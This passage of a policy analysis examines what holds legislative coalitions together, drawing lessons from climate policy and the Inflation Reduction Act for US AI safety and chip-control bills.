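Hawks and people who want a halt can still support the same chip controls. Whether they could also agree on a halt depends on who else stops. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models self-interested countries and finds that they benefit from a moratorium on superintelligence once losing control of it would be harmful enough.

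A simpler calculation with invented numbers illustrates this for a hawk. Suppose the hawk gives the United States a 60% chance of winning the race, values a win at +10 and a loss at −10, and sees a 10% chance that the race ends in a loss of control, valued at a further −C. Racing then has an expected value of 2 − 0.1C. If both countries stop, the value is 0, so the hawk should prefer a joint halt when C is above 20. If the United States stops alone, China wins, and the risk might fall only to 5%. The expected value is then −10 − 0.05C, which is better than racing only when C is above 240.

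*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* treats the spread of government AI safety institutes since 2023 as a sign that governments now take loss of control seriously, and concludes that a moratorium may be closer than people assume. This is weak evidence, because a government gives up far less by founding an institute than by agreeing to a moratorium. Britain and the United States have since renamed their institutes and given more prominence to other threats.

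Some hawks could therefore stay with a campaign for a joint, verified halt if they come to fear loss of control enough and trust the inspections, but nearly all would leave one that called for the United States to stop first.

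## What holds a linked coalition together or breaks it

A linked coalition has to stay together until its bill passes, and enough of it has to survive afterward to stop a later Congress from undoing the law. Research on Congress and on past reforms suggests six conditions that make this more likely. Climate policy is the best test of them, because campaigners linked it to jobs and industrial strength years before anyone tried the same with AI safety.

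### The partners want the same measure

A partner who wants a measure for its own sake has no reason to drop it once a deal is over. The test is whether each partner would vote for the measure if it came up alone. China hawks pass that test on chip controls, but few have shown that they would on audits of American AI developers.

Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed a theory of lasting alliances in the 1980s, called the advocacy coalition framework. An advocacy coalition is a group of politicians, officials, researchers and campaigners who share beliefs about a policy area and coordinate their work. *Theories of the Policy Process* (Sabatier, 2007) sorts those beliefs into three levels:

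- **Deep core beliefs** are general values, such as how far to trust governments or markets. People mostly acquire them in childhood.
- **Policy core beliefs** apply to a whole policy area. They include how serious a problem is, what causes it and whose welfare counts.
- **Secondary beliefs** concern details, such as one programme's budget.

People give up secondary beliefs most easily, while policy core beliefs hold each side of a dispute together. Sabatier therefore expects the two sides in a major dispute to keep mostly the same members for a decade or so. Fear also keeps allies close, because people remember defeats better than victories and tend to think their opponents more powerful and malicious than they are.

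On this theory, hawks and safety advocates should be reliable allies on chips but poor ones on other issues. They support the same export ban for different reasons, so they have no shared belief to unite them when the debate turns to what American developers must do.

The evidence for the theory is mixed. Weible and Nohrstedt (2012) report in *The advocacy coalition framework* that studies have found both stable membership and defections. Critics also think the framework neglects self-interest. *Advocacy Coalition Framework, self-interest and policy change in German munitions policy* (Policy & Politics, 2026) describes how Pechmann and Hinkel tried to fix this by adding "material beliefs", which concern an actor's own money or influence.

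Cooperation can also create shared beliefs. Kammerer and Ingold (2025), in *The Hierarchy of Beliefs and Coordination*, surveyed the organisations involved in Swiss climate policy three times between 2004 and 2022. Organisations that agreed were more likely to work together, and those that worked together came to agree more, even on policy core beliefs. Hawks who campaign alongside safety groups on chips might therefore come to share some of those groups' worries. But the Swiss changes took place over almost two decades, in a country with strong habits of compromise, and the American chip coalition is about two years old.

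### The parts are hard to separate

A package ties its parts together only on the day of the vote. Before then, a partner may try to unbundle it by passing only the part it wants. Afterwards, Congress can repeal one part and keep the rest.

A linked coalition is fragile if Congress could delete one part of the law and the other part would still work and still please its supporters. A coalition behind a law that combines preemption with audits is very fragile. If Congress deleted the audits, AI companies would keep their protection from state laws and would mostly be glad to lose the audits.

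Drafters could tie the two parts more closely. For example, a federal law could protect a company from state AI laws only while that company has an up-to-date federal audit. If the Commerce Department approved no auditors, no company would be protected, so companies would have a reason to press the department to approve some. A determined majority could still rewrite both clauses, but inaction would no longer favour one side.

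### Both sides keep their promises at the same time

Weingast and Marshall (1988), in *The Industrial Organization of Congress*, explain why a partner who benefits first may break the deal. Suppose some legislators want dams and others want an agency to regulate an industry, so they trade votes and both bills pass. Once the dams are built, nobody will take them away, but the agency needs Congress's support every year. The dams' supporters can now join the agency's opponents and abolish it. The agency's supporters may foresee this and refuse the trade, even though both groups would gain if everyone kept their word.

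Promising to vote for a partner's bill later has similar problems. The legislator who owes the vote may claim that voters back home have turned against the bill, and the partner can't easily check. The bill may also change, leaving both sides to argue over whether the promise covers the new text. Legislators care about their reputations, but Weingast and Marshall think reputation alone is not enough to make them keep such promises, partly because some of those who make them soon leave Congress.

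In the preemption example, whose numbers are invented, the 40 safety supporters gain 8 from a testing law and lose 5 from narrow preemption. If preemption starts at once and the tests have a probability p of never starting, the trade is worth 8(1 − p) − 5 to the safety supporters, so they should refuse it if p is above 37.5%. The 20 advocates of light regulation dislike the tests and would be better off if the tests never started. The July version of the FRONTIER Act has this weakness, because preemption would begin before the first audits.

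A linked deal can fail when leaders promise votes they don't control, as Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia found in 2022. Democrats needed his vote for the Inflation Reduction Act, their main climate law, and party leaders promised in return to pass a separate bill speeding up permits for energy projects. Manchin voted for the climate law in August. The leaders tried to keep their promise, but Manchin withdrew the permitting bill in September for lack of support, and a revised version in December got only 47 of the 60 votes it needed. He eventually got approval for a pipeline and some smaller permitting changes in a 2023 deal on the federal debt limit.

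Weingast and Marshall argue that committees guard against partners going back on a deal. In their model, only the committee responsible for a subject can bring a bill on it to the floor, and members keep their committee seats as long as they are re-elected. If the agency's supporters control its committee, they can block a repeal bill, even one that most of the chamber wants. Partners who sit on the same committee are safer still, because they can put both halves of a trade into one bill.

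The model assumes that parties have little control over their members, which no longer describes Congress well. The majority party takes every committee chair, and its leaders shape the biggest bills. A committee therefore protects a bargain mainly while the bargain's supporters control the chamber. Asking what each partner would lose by defaulting the day after it got what it wanted, and who could stop it, is a useful test of a coalition.

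### Neither party owns the cause

In *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013), the political scientist Eric Patashnik and the historian Julian Zelizer warn that a law passed by one party over the other's united opposition is especially vulnerable after it is enacted. The losing party is an organisation built to mobilise voters, so it can keep fighting the law for years.

Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan found that the more members vote against a law, the more likely a later Congress is to amend it. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell found that a new federal spending programme has about a 1% chance of ending in each of its first ten years. The risk rises when the balance of parties in Congress has changed since the programme began.

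The number of members of each party who voted for a law is an imperfect test of whether the coalition behind it will hold. In 1988, Congress passed the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act, which added prescription drug cover to public health insurance for older people, by a large majority. Opponents then falsely claimed that every older person would have to pay the top extra premium of $800, and Congress repealed the law about a year later.

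### Opponents are few, or the law compensates them

Opponents who lose a vote can try again when officials write the detailed rules or Congress sets the budget. They have a better chance if the law leaves their sources of power in place. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it also closed the agency that had protected them from competition, so the airlines could not use it to bring the old rules back. The tax reform of 1986 removed many loopholes but left the procedure for writing tax bills unchanged, and lobbyists used it to win new ones. Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* concludes that reforms last when they break up the old arrangements around a policy.

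Compensating opponents may be easier than defeating them. The negotiators of the 2026 chip bills compensated equipment makers by letting them apply for permission to service machines in China. A coalition can judge whether to make such a concession by listing who loses from a law, how much they lose, and which offices they can still use to weaken it.

### The law creates groups that will defend it

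People who benefit from a law will organise to keep it if the benefits are large enough and come soon enough. Under the original Social Security Act, workers began paying taxes in 1937 but would not have received monthly pensions until 1942. Congress moved the first payments up to 1940 and made them more generous, and the programme later became one of the most popular in the United States.

Spreading a law's benefits widely to win votes can leave it with nobody to defend it. In the 1960s the Model Cities programme was meant to give intensive help to about a dozen distressed cities. To win votes, its sponsors widened it until 227 congressional districts qualified, without adding money. No recipient got enough to make the programme worth defending, and within a few years it was merged into another.

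Laws against catastrophic AI risk are at a disadvantage here, because their main benefit is a disaster that doesn't happen. Patashnik and Zelizer note that laws with such widely spread benefits can still last if they pay someone to provide a service. Auditors are the obvious candidates. Annual audits would give them a steady income, so they would oppose repeal. But they would have less reason to defend strict audits, especially if AI companies choose and pay them.

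A sponsor can test this condition by naming the organisations that would lose money if Congress repealed the law next year, then checking whether any legislator likely to vote for repeal depends on those organisations.

### Do voters prefer climate policy in a package?

By 2019 many American climate campaigners had given up on a narrow bipartisan bill and were promoting a Green New Deal, which combined climate policy with jobs, housing and health care. *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action* (Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2020) tested whether the combination made climate policy more popular.

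In June and July 2019, they ran two conjoint experiments with 2,476 Americans, using the same method as the seven-country study of AI rules. In each experiment, respondents saw three pairs of climate packages and chose one from each pair. The packages in the first experiment varied in their sponsors, economic programme, social programme, carbon tax, cost to households and cost to the government. The table shows how some of these features changed the chance that people chose a package.

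| Feature of the package | Compared with | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Job guarantee | No economic programme | +12 |
| Unionised clean-energy jobs | No economic programme | +10 |
| Retraining for fossil-fuel workers | No economic programme | +6 |
| Affordable housing | No social programme | +11 |
| $15 minimum wage | No social programme | +9 |
| Free college tuition | No social programme | +8 |
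| Government-run health insurance | No social programme | +7 |
| Household energy bills rise by $35 a month | Rise of $10 | −12 |
| Household energy bills rise by $55 a month | Rise of $10 | −21 |
| Government spends $500 billion a year | $100 billion | −9 |

Every addition increased overall support, but some divided the parties. Health insurance and free college attracted Democrats and put off Republicans. The job programmes appealed more to Democrats, without clearly reducing Republican support. Republicans also preferred packages with sponsors from both parties. Cost mattered more than any of the additions, since raising monthly bills by $35 instead of $10 cancelled out the support gained from a job guarantee.

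The second experiment compared climate measures with one another. A clean electricity requirement raised support by 10 or 11 points. A plan to close coal plants by 2030 raised support by 9 points among Democrats and lowered it by about as much among Republicans.

These results are good evidence about which climate package people like best, but weaker evidence that a package can pass. Respondents had to choose one of two climate packages. In Congress, a bill has to beat current law, so a Republican who slightly prefers the package with a job guarantee may still vote against both. The experiment also included no campaign against the packages and could not measure whether support would last.

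### The Inflation Reduction Act

Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act in August 2022 with no Republican votes. The Senate tied, and Vice President Kamala Harris broke the tie. The act was the largest climate investment in American history, at around $370 billion, according to Black Belt News Network's *How will Trump's 'Big Beautiful Bill' impact US climate policy?*

Most of the money was to come through tax credits, which cut a company's or household's tax bill in return for investments such as solar farms or electric cars. The sponsors linked these credits to jobs and to competition with China. Companies got larger credits if they paid good wages or used American materials, and the main credit for new electric cars required final assembly in North America.

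The Inflation Reduction Act seemed likely to create powerful defenders. Companies announced most of the resulting factory investment in districts with Republican representatives. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans publicly asked their leaders not to repeal the energy credits hastily.

Four months later Congress passed Trump's tax and spending law, which cut many of the credits and passed the House by 218 votes to 214, as Krawczyk reported in *Trump signs ‘Big, Beautiful Bill,’ spelling disaster for clean energy*. Only two House Republicans voted against it, so at least 19 of the 21 voted for it. If two more Republicans had voted no, the vote would have tied and the bill would have failed.

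They had reasons to vote yes that had nothing to do with energy. The bill extended expiring tax cuts and was the president's top priority. Cutting the energy credits also raised revenue for the bill, according to the consultancy EY, so saving them would have left less money for tax cuts. Republicans cut the credits as part of a package, which is also how Democrats had passed them.

The table shows what happened to the main credits, using estimates from the Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025) and its second part. The estimates cover eight to ten years. A minus sign means the change costs the government money.

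| Credit | Main recipients | Change in 2025 | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric vehicles | Car buyers and businesses | Ended after September 2025 | $189.7 billion |
| Home solar panels and energy efficiency | Homeowners | Ended after 2025 | $98.6 billion |
| New clean power plants | Power companies | Early deadlines for wind and solar, longer for nuclear and others | $152.2 billion |
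| Clean-energy parts | Manufacturers | Cut back, but not ended | $48.8 billion |
| Existing nuclear plants | Power companies | Kept, with limits on foreign ties | None |
| Carbon capture | Industry and power companies | Kept, with higher payments for reusing carbon | −$10.9 billion |
| Clean fuels, including biodiesel | Fuel producers | Extended to the end of 2029 | −$25.7 billion |

Households lost the most. Almost 488,000 people claimed the credit for new electric cars in 2023, for an average of $6,709 each. But people who have already bought a car have no future credit to defend, and those who would have bought one in 2027 don't know yet that they would have. Manufacturers and nuclear operators, which expect payments every year and employ lobbyists, did much better. Republicans also tend to prefer nuclear power and biofuels to electric cars, so lobbying may not be the main reason.

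Timing also mattered. The 2025 law took back money that the government had set aside for community projects but not yet committed, according to BlueGreen Alliance's *An Update on Inflation Reduction Act Programs* (2025). Wind and solar projects that started construction before 2025 kept the older credits.

The link to competition with China lasted better than the climate policy it was meant to support. Congress extended restrictions on foreign ties to most of the surviving energy credits. It also opened the credit for clean-energy parts to producers of metallurgical coal, which is used to make steel. If safety advocates link their rules to competitiveness, a later Congress could likewise keep the parts aimed at China and drop the rest.

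The party condition therefore predicted the act's fate better than the condition about defenders. Local investment did not save most of the credits, but it may have helped manufacturers keep about half of theirs. Stuart Kasdin, who studies how budget rules affect programmes, told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that using the tax code can help a programme survive, but here it wasn't enough. None of the cuts would have become law in 2025 without the 2024 election, which gave Republicans the presidency and both chambers of Congress.

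### The conditions applied to AI

The table applies the six conditions to the main AI cases. The entries are judgements, and some are debatable.

| Case | Same measure wanted | Hard to separate | Promises kept together | Not tied to one party | Opponents few or compensated | Creates defenders | Result by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Partly | No | No, costs came before the promised growth | Yes | No | Few | Law, but negotiators agreed to delay high-risk duties |
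| California's SB 53 | Partly | No | No, CalCompute still needs money | No | Partly | Few | Law |
| Coalition against the 2025 moratorium | Yes | Yes, a single vote | Yes | Yes | No | Not needed | Won, then divided |
| GAIN AI Act | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, cloud companies | Removed from the defence bill |
| Three chip bills of 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, cloud companies | Set for the defence bill, no final vote yet |
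| FRONTIER Act, July version | No | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Some, mainly auditors | No vote |

The conditions do not explain the chip bills well. The GAIN AI Act and the three later bills have almost the same entries, yet negotiators removed the first and accepted the others. The main difference was that the White House did not fight the later bills, probably because of the Nvidia scandal and the Republicans' election losses. A coalition can meet most of the conditions and still lose to one opponent with enough power.

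SB 53 meets hardly any of the conditions but became law and remains in force. Democrats firmly control California's government, so a law tied to them is fairly safe there. Ties to one party endanger a law mainly when that party may soon lose power.

The coalition against the moratorium met most of the conditions but did not last, because its members wanted different federal laws. It did not need to last to win one vote, but five months later Trump targeted the same state laws with an executive order. Supporters of a blocked bill can try again, so a blocking coalition may have to re-form several times.

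The conditions correctly predicted trouble for the FRONTIER Act, whose partners wanted different things at different times. They can't explain why the partners started negotiating. News of Mythos's hacking abilities started the negotiations, and the Democrats' election victory changed the terms of the bargain.

In Sabatier's framework, shocks such as a disaster or a change of government are a common cause of major policy change, because they draw public attention and shift power between coalitions. But somebody still has to use the opportunity, as the chip coalition did with the bills it had already drafted.

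A law passed because of a shock may look unnecessary once people forget the shock. Patashnik and Zelizer give the example of the Civilian Conservation Corps, which employed jobless young men in the 1930s and lost its support when the Second World War created other work for them. A safety law passed in response to one rogue AI agent would be at greater risk than chip controls, which hawks wanted long before the Nvidia scandal.

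### How AI differs from climate

The Inflation Reduction Act's climate provisions mostly paid companies, while AI safety rules mostly impose duties on them. A safety law will therefore have fewer defenders, but Congress will also have less to gain from repealing it. Congress raised hundreds of billions of dollars for tax cuts by cutting the climate credits, but would raise almost nothing by abolishing requirements for safety plans and incident reports.

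That difference also affects how many votes a repeal needs. Both parties used the budget procedure that avoids the Senate filibuster, one to create the climate credits and the other to cut them. But Congress probably couldn't use it to repeal a duty to audit AI models, which has little direct effect on the budget. Opponents would normally need 60 Senate votes to repeal the duty, as supporters would to pass it. They could more easily weaken the law by cutting the enforcement office's budget or appointing someone to run the office who doesn't want to enforce the law.

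By 2022, the parties had also been fighting over climate for decades. They have no settled positions on AI yet, so a safety law could still pass with support from both.

A climate law can stay useful for years without amendment because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whichever power station emits it, but an AI law may go out of date within months. SB 53's computing threshold, for example, already excludes most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. Safety advocates therefore need a law that opponents can't easily weaken but regulators can easily update. Congress could write the basic duties into the law and let an agency change the threshold in either direction, though a hostile administration could then raise it until it covered hardly any models.
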